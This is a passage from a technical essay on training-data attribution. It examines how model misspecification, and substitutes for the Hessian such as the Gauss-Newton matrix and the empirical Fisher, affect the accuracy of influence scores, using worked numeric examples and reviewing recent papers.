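The left side is the squared error weighted by H, so errors count more in directions where the loss curves steeply. On the right, p is the number of parameters, h_min is the smallest eigenvalue of H, and C is a constant that depends on the two conditions on chance variation. The effective dimension p* is the trace of H⁻¹G. The bound falls in proportion to 1/N and grows with the square of p*, but it depends on p only through a logarithm. The minimum sample size for the bound to apply grows in proportion to p*.

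The square arises because two quantities proportional to p* are multiplied. An example's squared gradient, rescaled by H, averages exactly p*. The squared error in the fitted parameters is about p*/N, and this error carries over to the estimated Hessian because the researcher evaluates it at θ* instead of θ₀. The product of these two quantities is p*²/N.

In the two-group example, H⁻¹G is diag(1, 9), so p* is 10, compared with 2 for a correct model with the same two parameters. This raises the factor p*² from 4 to 100, so the same guarantee would require at least 25 times as much data, and probably more, since C also increases when gradients spread more widely.

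That overstates the effect of misspecification in this case. The main statement of the theorem assumes that R is at least 1, but a more detailed version in the appendix of Fisher and colleagues' paper allows R = 0 for squared loss. The bound then grows with p* rather than its square, so misspecification makes it 5 times larger. A direct calculation gives the same factor. With exactly 100 points in each group, the average squared error of the parameter shift for a fresh example is 0.10, and it would be 0.02 if both variances were 1.

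Misspecification can also make scores easier to estimate. If the second group's variance were 0.25 instead of 9, p* would be 1.25, which is lower than in the correct model. When G and H have the same eigenvectors, p* is the sum over all directions of gradient variance divided by curvature. In a model with 1,000 parameters, p* is 500,500 if this ratio is 1 in the first direction, 2 in the second and so on, but about 1.64 if the ratio is 1, then 1/4, then 1/9 and so on. Fisher and colleagues study different rates of decay and find that p* can stay bounded however many parameters the model has, or grow exponentially with their number.

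They also bound the error from treating a finite change in weight as infinitesimal. If the example's own gradient and Hessian stay bounded near θ₀, this error shrinks as the added weight ε and the ratio p*/N shrink. When R = 0, the p*/N term drops out, which fits the two-group example, where the error was 1% for either variance.

In 2020, Broderick and colleagues proposed searching for the small fraction α of the data whose removal would change a query most, using the sum of influence scores to predict the change. Another theorem bounds the squared error in this predicted maximum by a constant multiple of p*/((1 − α)²N), up to logarithmic factors. It does not bound the error from using a sum of individual scores to approximate the effect of removing the examples together.

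The sample limits accuracy, so solving the linear system for H⁻¹v to many decimal places helps little. Fisher and colleagues add the solver's error to the statistical error and compare methods by the number of Hessian-vector products needed to reach a given total error. Stochastic gradient descent, which coincides with LiSSA for a single run, converges slowly to the exact solution. A variance-reduced version converges much faster, but its advantage nearly disappears when statistical error is included. For most of the methods they consider, a larger p* also means more computation, because reaching the same accuracy takes more examples.

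The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Its bound would be of little use for them anyway, since a smallest curvature of 0.0001 multiplies the bound by 10,000 and a curvature of zero makes it infinite.

### Fisher and colleagues' experiments

The simplest tests fitted ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients) or logistic regression to simulated data with nine input variables. The data were generated so that both models would be slightly wrong. In the regression task, a tenth of the points had noise from a much wider distribution, and in the classification task, the log-odds had similar noise. Over 100 repetitions, the squared error of the parameter shift fell in proportion to 1/N, as the bound predicts.

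Using real data, the researchers predicted people's health from a survey from a 2008 lottery for Medicaid places in Oregon, and household consumption from a study of a Mexican cash-transfer programme. Each dataset had about 20,000 usable records, and the full dataset stood in for the population. The smallest subsamples had 49 records and the largest had between 5,800 and 6,600. The 1/N rate held approximately for the number of healthy days reported in Oregon. It did not hold for Oregon's yes-or-no measure of health or for the Mexican data, although the error stayed below the bound throughout. Fisher and colleagues suggest that using the full dataset as the population may explain the departures from the 1/N rate. That is plausible, since the largest subsamples contained about 30% of the full data and would partly agree with it for that reason alone. Staying below the bound is weak evidence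 in any case, because the theorem does not specify the bound's constants.

The theorem does not cover the tests on attention-based models. One test used BART-base, a language model with 139 million parameters, to answer factual questions, and the other used DistilGPT-2, with 82 million parameters, to continue Wikipedia passages by ten tokens. The Hessians had negative curvatures, so the researchers added damping, with λ = 100 for the questions and λ = 1 for the passages. Permuting hidden units changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour, so they measured errors in the predicted change of test loss rather than in the parameters.

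For question answering, the error, measured against a reference set of about 4,500 questions, fell about tenfold as the training set grew from 40 to 300. Fisher and colleagues put the rate at N^−1.5, although a tenfold fall over that range is about N^−1.1. Both are faster than the N^−0.5 that the theorem implies for an error that has not been squared. For text continuation, the error varied widely and showed no clear trend between 40 and 724 passages. The researchers' explanation is that when many continuations are acceptable, no single passage should have much influence on any one of them, so the estimates are mostly noise.

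One weakness of the favourable result is that fine-tuning ran for only 20 iterations at a learning rate of one millionth. If an iteration means a single optimiser step, the weights moved by at most about 0.00002, and models trained on 49 and on 743 questions would have been nearly identical. The experiment would then have tested whether the average Hessian stabilises as data accumulate, but would barely have tested whether the fitted parameters do. The damping of 100 also makes the result depend little on the flatter directions of the Hessian, which are the hardest to estimate.

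With few training questions, the most influential ones tended to resemble the test question on the surface, for instance in the type of question, while with more training questions they tended to share its topic. A researcher who read the top-ranked examples from a small fine-tuning run could therefore be misled about what would matter in a larger one.

### The same example in a different training set

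The best-fitting line for y = x² had a different slope for each range of inputs. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) proves that, for least squares in general, the fitted coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the true average response is not linear. Influence scores are derivatives of those coefficients, and they also depend on the inputs.

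If half the training inputs for that line, y = θx, are 1 and half are 2, and the responses have no noise, the best slope is 1.8. With the slope as the query, an example's score is x(y − θx) divided by the average of x², which gives −0.32 at x = 1 and +0.32 at x = 2. Adding examples at x = 3, so that each input value makes up a third of the data, raises the best slope to about 2.57. The score at x = 2 then changes from +0.32 to −0.49, although the example is the same and still lies exactly on the true curve.

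Even when the model is correct, the mix of inputs can change the size of a score, because the Hessian depends on the inputs. It cannot change the sign by changing an example's residual, because each residual at the true parameter is fixed. In this example, fitting y = θx² would leave no residuals, so every score would be zero in both training sets.

Buja and colleagues use this difference to define correctness for a single quantity, or functional, instead of a whole model. In the second of the two papers, they call a functional well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. They prove that this holds exactly when the influence function, averaged over the possible responses at each input, is zero for every input. Noise still gives individual examples positive or negative scores, but the scores at each input average to zero. When the functional is misspecified,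 the average is positive at some inputs and negative at others.

The two-group model is right about its means by this definition, although it is wrong about a variance. The residuals average zero within each group, so changing the proportion of the groups would not change either mean. By contrast, if a language model persistently gave chemical terms too little probability, chemistry papers would have a systematic collective influence, and its size would depend on how much chemistry the rest of the corpus contained.

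Buja and colleagues fitted a linear model of the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the percentage of minority residents was 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.16, so it appeared indistinguishable from zero. They then refitted the model several times, each time giving more weight to tracts with a different range of minority percentages. The coefficient appeared negative when tracts with low percentages got more weight and positive when tracts with high percentages did. Changing the weights would also have changed a ranking of the tracts by their influence on this coefficient.

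Researchers can use this reweighting to check any quantity of interest. If a fitted value changes substantially when they shift weight between kinds of input, its influence scores apply only to mixtures close to the original. The check can miss problems, because a wrong model may look right over a narrow range of inputs. For example, a short piece of a curve is nearly straight, so a linear model fitted only there will seem well-specified.

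### Badly fitted examples

In least squares, an example's gradient is its input times its residual, up to sign, so examples the model fits badly get large gradients and often large influence scores. Misspecification can concentrate these large scores in one part of the data.

Suppose the two groups now share one true mean, which the model estimates with a single parameter. Since the model assumes equal variances, its estimate is the plain average of all 200 points, and deleting a point with residual r moves it by about r/200. A typical residual is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, so a typical deletion moves the estimate by 0.005 or 0.015. A model with the right variances would give each point in the second group a ninth of the weight of a point in the first, and the typical shifts would be 0.009 for the first group and 0.003 for the second. A typical point in the second group therefore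 has three times the influence of one in the first under the wrong model, but would have only a third as much under the right one.

The same thing can happen with text. The gradient with respect to a language model's output scores has an entry for the actual next token, and its size is one minus the probability the model gave that token. The entry is 0.01 for a token predicted with probability 0.99 and 0.98 for one predicted with probability 0.02. Unpredictable text, such as a random serial number, has large gradients even in a correct model, but there they cancel out on average. In a misspecified model they can persist in one direction however long training lasts, as with the chemical terms. Such text does influence the model, even if a better model would learn little from it.

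### Freedman's objection

In a 2006 article, the statistician David Freedman questioned the value of the sandwich estimator, which gives valid standard errors for a misspecified model. Rodriguez (2007) relayed his argument in *Why not always specify robust standard errors?*, a post to a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata. If a model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are nearly correct, and robust ones are unlikely to help much. If the model is badly wrong, robust standard errors describe the uncertainty of a parameter that may not be worth estimating. The same objection applies to influence scores, which in that case would be accurate derivatives of a meaningless number.

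Some statisticians answer that the parameter of a wrong model can still be informative as an approximation. In *Assumption Lean Regression*, Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018) propose treating regression models openly as approximations to the true response, whose parameters are functionals of the data's distribution, whatever it is. This makes the parameter well defined, but Freedman's complaint was that it might not be interesting. Buja and colleagues acknowledge this by separating the definition of a quantity from the question of whether it is meaningful for a given distribution.

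Misspecification is less of a problem for training-data attribution, because attribution is about the fitted model and not the world. When Koh and Liang traced a hospital model's error to four children in its training data, they wanted to know why the model had made that prediction. The answer would have been just as useful to someone repairing the model even if it described diabetic patients poorly. Likewise, people have good reason to ask which documents affected a deployed language model's outputs, whether or not θ₀ describes human text.

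If the question is about one particular fitted model, the right quantity is û(z), computed from that model's own training set, and its distance from the population value u(z) is not an error. Abadie, Imbens and Zheng draw a similar distinction in regression. The usual target is the best approximation averaged over the population's inputs, but they argue that the best approximation over the sample's inputs is sometimes more interesting, and its variance is generally smaller. Fisher and colleagues' bound matters to a developer who plans to retrain on fresh data from the same source and wants to know whether the scores will carry over.

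The reply fails when someone reads a score as evidence about what the data mean. In the shared-mean example, an analyst who equated influence with informativeness would conclude that the noisy group was the most informative about the true mean, when the clean group is far more informative. Searching for mislabelled data by looking for large scores would flag a correct label on the curve y = x². With inputs at 1, 2 and 3, the example at x = 3 has the largest score, 0.83, although its label is accurate and the error comes only from fitting a straight line. In Los Angeles, a tract that raised the coefficient for minority residents would not be evidence that their presence increases homelessness, since the coefficient changes sign across the city.

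The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because their training examples are statements that people can read. One of Fisher and colleagues' test questions was whether Goldmoon, a character in fantasy novels, is male or female. One of the most influential training questions was about the gender of Jacques Rivard, with the answer "male". Training on that answer may well affect the model's answer about Goldmoon, who is female, but Rivard's gender is not evidence about hers.

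## The Hessian and the matrices used in its place

An influence score keeps its meaning under a misspecified model only if it is calculated with the Hessian itself. Calculations for large networks almost never use the Hessian, and commonly substitute the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Fisher information or the empirical Fisher. These matrices take less computation because they don't need second derivatives of the network, and none has negative curvature. All three agree with the Hessian at the minimum if the model is correctly specified and there is plenty of data, but under misspecification they can differ from it, some much more than others.

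### Splitting the Hessian in two

Before a language model gives probabilities to the possible next tokens, it computes one number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. Write u_c for the logit of token c. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(u_c) / Σₖ exp(uₖ)

If the actual next token is y, the loss is −log p_y, which equals −u_y + log Σₖ exp(uₖ). Its derivative with respect to the logit u_c is the prediction error e_c, which is p_c − 1 if c = y and p_c otherwise. The second derivatives with respect to the logits form the matrix W = diag(p) − ppᵀ. W does not depend on y, because y enters the loss only through the term −u_y, which is linear in the logits.

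The logits in turn depend on the parameters. Let B be the matrix of their first derivatives, with one row per logit. Applying the chain rule twice gives, for a single prediction,

∇²L = BᵀWB + Σ_c e_c ∇²u_c

Averaging the first term over the data gives the Gauss-Newton matrix, and averaging the second gives a matrix R. The Hessian H is the sum of the two matrices.

To see when R matters, fix the preceding text and let the next token vary. The second derivatives ∇²u_c stay the same whatever comes next. If token c really follows this text with probability q_c, its prediction error averages p_c − q_c, and therefore

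R = E[Σ_c (p_c − q_c) ∇²u_c]

where the average runs over preceding texts. If the model's probabilities are right, R is zero. The single errors need not be small for this, since even a perfect model will sometimes give a token probability 0.02 and then see it occur. R is also zero if the logits are linear in the parameters, as in logistic regression, because then ∇²u_c is zero. That holds however wrong the probabilities are.

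The gradient of the loss on one prediction is Bᵀe, so its outer product is BᵀeeᵀB. The Fisher information averages this outer product over labels drawn from the model's own probabilities, and for softmax outputs the average of eeᵀ is then exactly W. The Fisher information therefore equals the Gauss-Newton matrix at every parameter setting, whether or not the model is correct. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, give the general condition for this equality, which is that the network's outputs must be the natural parameters of an exponential family. This covers squared error with a fixed variance as well as softmax.

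The empirical Fisher uses the same outer products with the actual labels. Now eeᵀ averages

diag(q) − qqᵀ + (p − q)(p − q)ᵀ

which is W when q = p and generally something else when it is not. Suppose a model gives probability 0.9 to an outcome that happens 60% of the time. With one logit for a yes-or-no outcome, the Gauss-Newton weight is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the average squared error under the real frequencies is 0.33. An overconfident model thus makes the empirical Fisher far too large, and linearity in the parameters does nothing to help.

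Replacing the Gauss-Newton matrix with the Fisher information requires no assumption about the data. Replacing the Hessian with either matrix introduces an error that is the product of the bias in the probabilities and the curvature of the logits, so the error is small if either factor is small. Using the empirical Fisher also requires the model to capture the spread of the labels correctly, and this is the substitution that relies on the information equality.

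Some networks come close to the linear case. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) points out that very wide networks can stay nearly linear in their parameters throughout training. It also discusses networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The output w₂·ReLU(w₁x) is piecewise linear in w₁ alone and linear in w₂ alone, so its only non-zero second derivative is the mixed one. In such a network, R has non-zero entries only between layers. Methods that already discard those entries, such as K-FAC, therefore lose nothing more by using the Gauss-Newton matrix. Most transformers have smooth activations, so for them this result holds at best approximately.

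### All four matrices in one small model

The two-group example cannot illustrate R because its model is linear. A second example uses a model with one parameter, θ, that predicts θ for one kind of input and θ² for another, equally common kind, with squared error and an assumed variance of 1. Suppose the real averages are 3 and 0, and the real variance is 1 for both. No θ matches both averages. The best fit is θ = 1, where the first prediction is 2 too low and the second is 1 too high.

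The derivatives of the two predictions are 1 and 2, so the Gauss-Newton matrix is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The second prediction has second derivative 2 and an average error of 1, which adds (2 × 1)/2 = 1, so H is 3.5. With actual labels, the squared gradient averages 4 + 1 = 5 for the first kind of input and 4 × (1 + 1) = 8 for the second, so the empirical Fisher is (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5. If the real averages were both 1, θ would again be 1 and all four matrices would equal 2.5.

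| Matrix | Labels used | Second derivatives of the outputs | Two groups | One curved parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian | actual | included | diag(0.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Gauss-Newton | none needed here | left out | diag(0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Fisher information | drawn from the model | left out | diag(0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Empirical Fisher | actual | left out | diag(0.5, 4.5) | 6.5 |

In the curved model, Gauss-Newton scores are 40% too large and empirical-Fisher scores are 46% too small. With a single parameter, each method gets every score wrong by the same factor, so the ranking of the training examples does not change, but with two parameters it may.

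### How the wrong matrix reverses a ranking

In the earlier example with two groups of 100 points, the model assumes variance 1 for both groups, but the second group's true variance is 9. The query here is the sum of the two means, μ₁ + μ₂, whose gradient is (1, 1). The two points to compare are a first-group point with residual 2 and a second-group point with residual 3.

With H = diag(0.5, 0.5), the scores are 2/0.5 = 4 for the first point and 3/0.5 = 6 for the second. With the empirical Fisher, diag(0.5, 4.5), they are 2/0.5 = 4 and 3/4.5 = 0.67, which ranks the second point far below the first. But the second point is more influential, since removing it lowers the sum by 3/99, or 0.030, while removing the first lowers it by 2/99, or 0.020. The empirical Fisher predicts a drop of 0.0033 for the second point, about a ninth of the real effect.

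The empirical Fisher reflects the real noise, but it doesn't give the scores that a better model would have. If the model assumed the correct variance of 9 for the second group, that point's gradient would shrink to 3/9 in size and the second entry of H to 1/18. The score would still be 6, because a group's mean responds to its members in the same way however noisy they are.

The reversal depends on the query. If the query were μ₂ alone, the empirical Fisher would shrink every second-group score ninefold without changing the order within the group. For queries that depend on both groups, the shrinkage lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Summed scores from H would rank models retrained on random halves of the data almost perfectly. Summed scores from the empirical Fisher would understate the second group's contribution, which causes most of the real variation, and the LDS for this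 query would be about 0.58.

Heavy damping can hide the problem. Adding λ to both diagonal entries of the empirical Fisher restores the correct order once λ exceeds 7.5. But 7.5 is larger than either entry, so the method then does little more than compare gradients.

### The case against the empirical Fisher

Kunstner and colleagues studied optimisation, where the inverse of one of these matrices rescales each training step, but most of their argument also applies to influence scores. They fitted logistic regressions to simulated points from two classes. When the classes had the same covariance, the log-odds were linear in the inputs, so the model was correct, and the empirical Fisher came close to the Fisher information at the minimum. When the covariances differed, the empirical Fisher could be arbitrarily wrong, even at the minimum and with a large sample. R is zero in logistic regression,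 so the Fisher information equals the Hessian in all these fits, and the discrepancy comes entirely from the empirical Fisher.

The misspecified models also classified more points correctly, at least 85% compared with 73% for the correctly specified model, because the correctly specified model's classes overlapped more. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the empirical Fisher is safe to use.

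Kunstner and colleagues answer two earlier arguments for using the empirical Fisher. One is that it formally counts as a Gauss-Newton matrix, a name that covers any matrix obtained by writing the loss as an outer function of an inner one and ignoring the curvature of the inner one. The empirical Fisher results when the inner function is the probability of the actual label and the outer function is −log. For squared error, that probability is an exponential, which the logarithm cancels, but this split keeps the curvature of the logarithm and discards that of the exponential. The approximation therefore loses the usual guarantee that it improves as the errors shrink. In least squares, the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual, so it tends to zero as the fit becomes perfect, while the Hessian does not. Kunstner and colleagues propose tightening the definition to require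 that the slope of the outer function be able to reach zero, which the slope of −log never does for a probability.

The other argument is that the empirical Fisher approaches the Fisher information when the model fits well. This is true if the model family contains the real distribution and there is enough data to find it, but people often take "fits well" to mean only that training has reached a minimum. A very flexible network might meet the first condition, but it would then probably fail the second by memorising its training set.

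Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that optimisers based on the empirical Fisher work well in practice. They tentatively suggest that the matrix measures noise in the gradients, so dividing by it shortens steps in noisy directions. That could help an optimiser that uses a few examples at a time. But this explanation gives no reason to divide by the same matrix in an influence score, which describes where the minimum moves, not the steps an optimiser takes to reach it.

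Their 2019 evidence comes from small regressions chosen as counterexamples. Around the same time, Thomas and colleagues studied similar confusions among these matrices in work on information criteria, which estimate how much worse a model will do on new data than on its training data. Neither group studied influence scores in this work.

Kunstner and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information takes no more computation than the empirical Fisher. It requires drawing one label per example from the model's own predictions and computing the gradient with that label. They suspect that people rarely do this because common software libraries make it inconvenient. The terminology is also confusing, because authors closer to statistics often use "empirical Fisher" for the safe version, which averages over the observed inputs but still takes its labels from the model.

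In text, using the actual labels introduces a further error when a model's mistakes add up within a document, as with the underrated chemical terms. Drawing each token's label from the model, given the real preceding text, avoids this error. Suppose that along some direction each of a chemistry paper's 1,000 tokens has curvature 1 and a gradient with variance 1 and mean 0.1, and that other documents cancel this mean. The paper's total curvature is 1,000. The square of its summed gradient averages 11,000, with 1,000 from the variance and 100² = 10,000 from the mean. The empirical Fisher is therefore eleven times too large for papers of this kind, which makes scores along that direction too small.

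### Which matrix each method uses

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to approximate the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its correction step averages squared gradients, which estimates Gauss-Newton curvature if the labels come from the model and the empirical Fisher if they come from the training data. An EK-FAC implementation may do either. Kunstner and colleagues list the 2018 paper that introduced EK-FAC among those that use the empirical Fisher, and say that others have reimplemented K-FAC that way too. Users of such a library can tell which matrix it estimates by checking where it gets its labels.

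LoGra and TrackStar are two methods for language models that compress and store each training example's gradient. Li and colleagues, whose LoRIF builds on them, describe the matrix in all of these methods as GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is now one training example's compressed gradient, and call it a damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Their influence formula uses gradients of the training loss. If the rows of G are also gradients of that loss, the labels come from the data and the matrix is the empirical Fisher. The two names are interchangeable only if the model is correctly specified.

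Li and colleagues found that, for GPT-2 small, keeping only the strongest directions of this matrix, which saves memory, gave nearly the same LDS as using the full matrix. This comparison is only between the matrix and smaller versions of itself, so it cannot show whether labels drawn from the model would have done better.

DataInf, a method for fine-tuned models, has the same mismatch between formula and justification. *HyperINF* (Zhou, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) sets out its derivation, which starts from the information equality, with labels averaged over the model's distribution, but arrives at a formula containing the gradients of the actual training examples. Inverting an average of outer products takes a lot of computation, but a single outer product plus λI has a simple closed-form inverse, so DataInf approximates the full inverse by inverting each example's matrix separately and averaging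 the results.

In the two-group example with λ = 0.1, correctly inverting the damped empirical Fisher gives the two points scores of 3.3 and 0.65, which is the wrong order. DataInf's shortcut gives 13.1 and 16.8, which is the right order. A first-group example has no gradient along μ₂, so its own damped inverse along μ₂ is 1/λ = 10, and half the examples contribute this value to the average, which is close to a multiple of the identity. DataInf avoids the reversal here because the shortcut adds a second error that nearly removes the matrix's effect, leaving scores close to those from the plain comparison of gradients, which failed on the handwritten 7s.

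HyperINF is designed to compute a more accurate inverse for models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large weight matrix. For a thin matrix with d rows and r columns, the full curvature block has (rd)² entries. Zhou and colleagues replace it with a d × d matrix A that all r columns share, which has 256 times fewer entries when r = 16. They then invert A by Schulz's method, which repeats the update X ← X + X(I − AX). Once X is close to A⁻¹, each step roughly squares the error.

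The smaller matrix relies on assumptions that Zhou and colleagues call idealised. When the labels are drawn from the model, the columns of the gradient must be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero. Under these labels, the gradient averages zero at any parameter setting. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the zero mean could hold once training has converged, but convergence concerns the average under the training labels. Neither a zero mean nor convergence makes the columns independent.

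Zhou and colleagues tested the inversion methods on matrices built from random normal vectors, comparing each method's answer with the exact one. HyperINF reached a low error as the matrices grew, while DataInf and LiSSA often ended up far off. This is good evidence of how accurately the methods invert a matrix, but it doesn't show whether the matrix being inverted resembles the Hessian. In the two-group example, an accurate inverse of the empirical Fisher produces the wrong ranking.

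### TRAK and the cost of linearising

TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a standard formula for leaving out one example. Its matrix uses gradients of the model's output rather than of the loss, so TRAK never squares a prediction error. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, write the matrix as Φᵀ diag(ℓ̈) Φ, which is a compressed Gauss-Newton matrix. Each row of Φ is one example's compressed output gradient, and ℓ̈ lists the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

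Park and colleagues report that replacing the weights ℓ̈ with 1 hardly changed their results, and they used the simpler form ΦᵀΦ. In a logistic regression, this gives a point predicted with probability 0.99 the same weight as one predicted with probability 0.5, although the points' Gauss-Newton weights are 0.0099 and 0.25. This error would exist even if the model were correctly specified.

For squared error, the weights are 1. Without compression, TRAK's matrix in the two-group example is diag(100, 100), which is 200 times H, so the ranking is correct. The full version of the formula also divides by one minus the example's leverage, the share of its own prediction that the example determines. Here the leverage is 1/100, so the division changes the predicted change from r/100 to r/99, which is the exact effect of deletion.

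Tong and colleagues analyse how much error each step adds. They assume that there are fewer parameters than training examples and that the data come from the model, so their theorems do not cover misspecification. They consider two extremes, a test point identical to a training example and one independent of the training set. The leave-one-out formula adds negligible error in both cases, whereas linearisation adds an error of the same order as the influence itself.

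In a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters, they compared each step with actual retraining. Linearisation raised the 95th percentile of influence from its true value of 0.61 to 1.09 for test points identical to a training example, and from 0.067 to 0.121 for independent test points. Both rose by similar factors, so the scores still separated influential examples from the rest, but they would have been unreliable for ranking examples exactly or estimating the size of their influence.

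In a correct model, R is zero on average over the whole distribution at the true parameters. This is limited reassurance, because the errors at the fitted parameters need not cancel in the setting Tong and colleagues study, where the number of parameters grows with the data. Linearisation removes the same second derivatives that the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out, and it also linearises the query.

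Compression damaged the ranking more. Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of influence for identical test points by the 95th percentile for independent ones, so a ratio above 1 means a clean separation. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influence and 1.49 after linearisation. Keeping three quarters of the dimensions gave 1.42, half gave 1.11, a quarter gave 0.89 and a tenth gave 0.42. According to their theorem, keeping k of d dimensions shrinks large influences in proportion to k/d but small ones only in proportion to √(k/d), so heavy compression brings the two closer together. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose true distribution is unknown, showed qualitatively the same pattern.

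### What each replacement costs in trained networks

Hong and colleagues replaced the Hessian with matrices that are easier to compute, one step at a time, and measured how each step affected the LDS. They trained networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 × 8 pixels, and used smooth activations so that R would not vanish within layers. They moved from the Hessian to the Gauss-Newton matrix, then to its within-layer blocks, then to EK-FAC and finally to K-FAC. To compute the LDS, they retrained on 100 random halves of the data with 50 random seeds each, about 5,000 models for every setting.

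The Hessian consistently did about as well as the Gauss-Newton matrix or better, and the within-layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. A more accurate matrix generally gave a higher LDS, which was not guaranteed because the influence formula is itself only an approximation for a network.

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix mattered less the longer the networks were trained. In eight-layer networks trained for 10 epochs (passes over the data), this replacement accounted for 72% of the total drop in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC, though for under 4% of the error in the matrix. Its share of the LDS drop was 19% after 100 epochs and 5% after 1,000. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 47% of the drop, and using K-FAC's cruder curvatures instead of EK-FAC's accounted for 39%. The total drop also shrank with longer training, because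 the methods grew more alike.

The decline fits the formula for R. Early in training, the probabilities are systematically wrong, and those errors enter the Hessian through the second derivatives of the logits. Late in training, a network this size can fit 1,617 images almost perfectly, and R then nearly vanishes on the training set whether or not the model is correctly specified. Language models see most of their text only once or a few times and never predict it with certainty. Their R can vanish only if the errors cancel across examples, so the 5% figure may be too optimistic for them.

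Hong and colleagues did not test the empirical Fisher, so their results cannot show how much worse it would perform. Instead of damping, they ignored all directions with curvature below 0.0001 in absolute value. They did not test other thresholds, and they caution that the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models or transformers.

### The defence of Fisher-based scores

People who deliberately use the Fisher information have defended it in two ways. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, start from the information equality and replace the average over the model's labels with an average over the training labels. This turns the Fisher information into the Hessian if the model's distribution is close to the real one. They add that they found similar examples with either matrix in practice, but give no figures. Their condition is stricter than necessary, because the two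 matrices are equal for logistic regression, one of their test models, however badly it fits.

Barshan and colleagues' method provides a better reason to use the Fisher information. They wanted training examples that explain a prediction, but ordinary influence scores kept returning the same outliers, so they divided each score by a measure of how much the example changes the model overall. One version divides by the square root of the example's influence on its own loss, computed with the Fisher information. The top-scoring example is then the one that most affects the query for a fixed change in the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new models. The Fisher information is the right matrix for measuring that change even when both models are wrong, because the divergence compares the models only with each other.

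For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, they collected the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Ordinary influence selected only 4,869 distinct images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.51. The relative version selected 26,550, with an average probability of 0.92. Its examples are more typical and more specific to each test image, but someone deciding which point to delete would want the original scores, because the relative scores no longer estimate the effect of deletion. In the two-group example, the scores of 4 and 6 both become 1.41, because the division cancels the size of the residual.

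The other defence bounds the error directly. Lev and Wilson (2024), in *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, use the Fisher information with the labels averaged exactly over the model's predictions, so no training label enters the matrix. For strongly convex losses, they bound the distance between the estimated parameters and those obtained by actually retraining without an example. Two of the terms in the bound resemble those in earlier results for the Hessian. The extra term is proportional to

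g · C · Ē / n

where g is the size of the deleted example's gradient, C limits how quickly the first derivatives of the model's outputs can change, n is the number of training examples, and Ē is the sum of the sizes of all the prediction errors. The term disappears if the model is linear in its parameters, since C is then zero, or if it fits every training example perfectly. These are the conditions under which R vanishes exactly.

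The bound depends on Ē, which adds up the sizes of the errors, so errors that would cancel in R accumulate in Ē. A perfect model of unpredictable text would have a large Ē and an R of zero. The bound is therefore likely to be far too pessimistic for language models, even setting aside that their losses are not convex.

Lev and Wilson's experiments suggest that the difference between using the Fisher information and using the Hessian is often small in practice. They trained two convolutional networks to tell planes from cars in a subset of CIFAR-10 and computed scores for the 30 test images with the highest loss. The most influential training images were the same with both matrices, and no score differed by more than 20% of the largest one. In a separate task, they removed examples that made small networks less fair on data about income, crime and medical costs, and both matrices gave similar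 results. The Fisher version was faster throughout, since it needs only first derivatives of the network. However, agreement on a few top images is a lenient test, and agreement with the Hessian doesn't show that the scores match the effects of retraining.

The Fisher information clearly did better than the Hessian in one of Lev and Wilson's tests. They trained a two-layer network with 30,000 hidden units on the income data, with almost no penalty on large weights, and used each matrix to estimate the test loss from models that left out about a fifth of the training set. The Fisher-based estimate followed the real test loss as training went on and took about half the computing time. The Hessian-based estimate was so unstable that it gave no valid values. They chose this width to make the Hessian nearly impossible to invert, and in that situation the exact matrix can give worse answers than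 an approximation to it.

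## Flat curvature, unfinished training and large parameter counts

Lev and Wilson's very wide network had a Hessian that was nearly impossible to invert, and it would have been just as hard if the network had been correctly specified. Influence scores for large networks also disagree with retraining because training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and because there can be as many parameters as training examples. Such networks are almost always misspecified too, so it is easy to blame misspecification for errors that a correctly specified model would also have.

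### Directions with no curvature

Even a small, correct model can have a singular (non-invertible) Hessian. Suppose the data are normal with variance 1, and the model predicts their mean as a + b, with parameters a and b. Training can determine the sum a + b but not the individual values. All four entries of the Hessian are 1, so its eigenvalues, the curvatures along two perpendicular directions, are 2 and 0. G has the same entries, so the information equality holds, but the influence formula fails because it requires the Hessian's inverse.

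In this model the failure is harmless, because every prediction depends only on a + b. If the query is a + b and a data point lies r above the fitted mean, the damped score is 2r/(2 + λ), which approaches r as the damping λ shrinks. But in a neural network, a direction can be flat for all the training texts and still change the output on a new text, so the score for that text depends on λ.

Suppose a Hessian has curvature 1 in one direction and a near-zero curvature c in the other. The query's gradient is (1, 1), and a training example's gradient is (−1, 0.01). With damping λ, the example's score is 1/(1 + λ) − 0.01/(c + λ).

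| Curvature of the flatter direction | No damping | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −9.00 | −4.00 | +0.08 | +0.81 |
| 0 | undefined | −9.00 | −0.01 | +0.81 |
| −0.005 | +3.00 | +3.50 | −1.01 | +0.80 |

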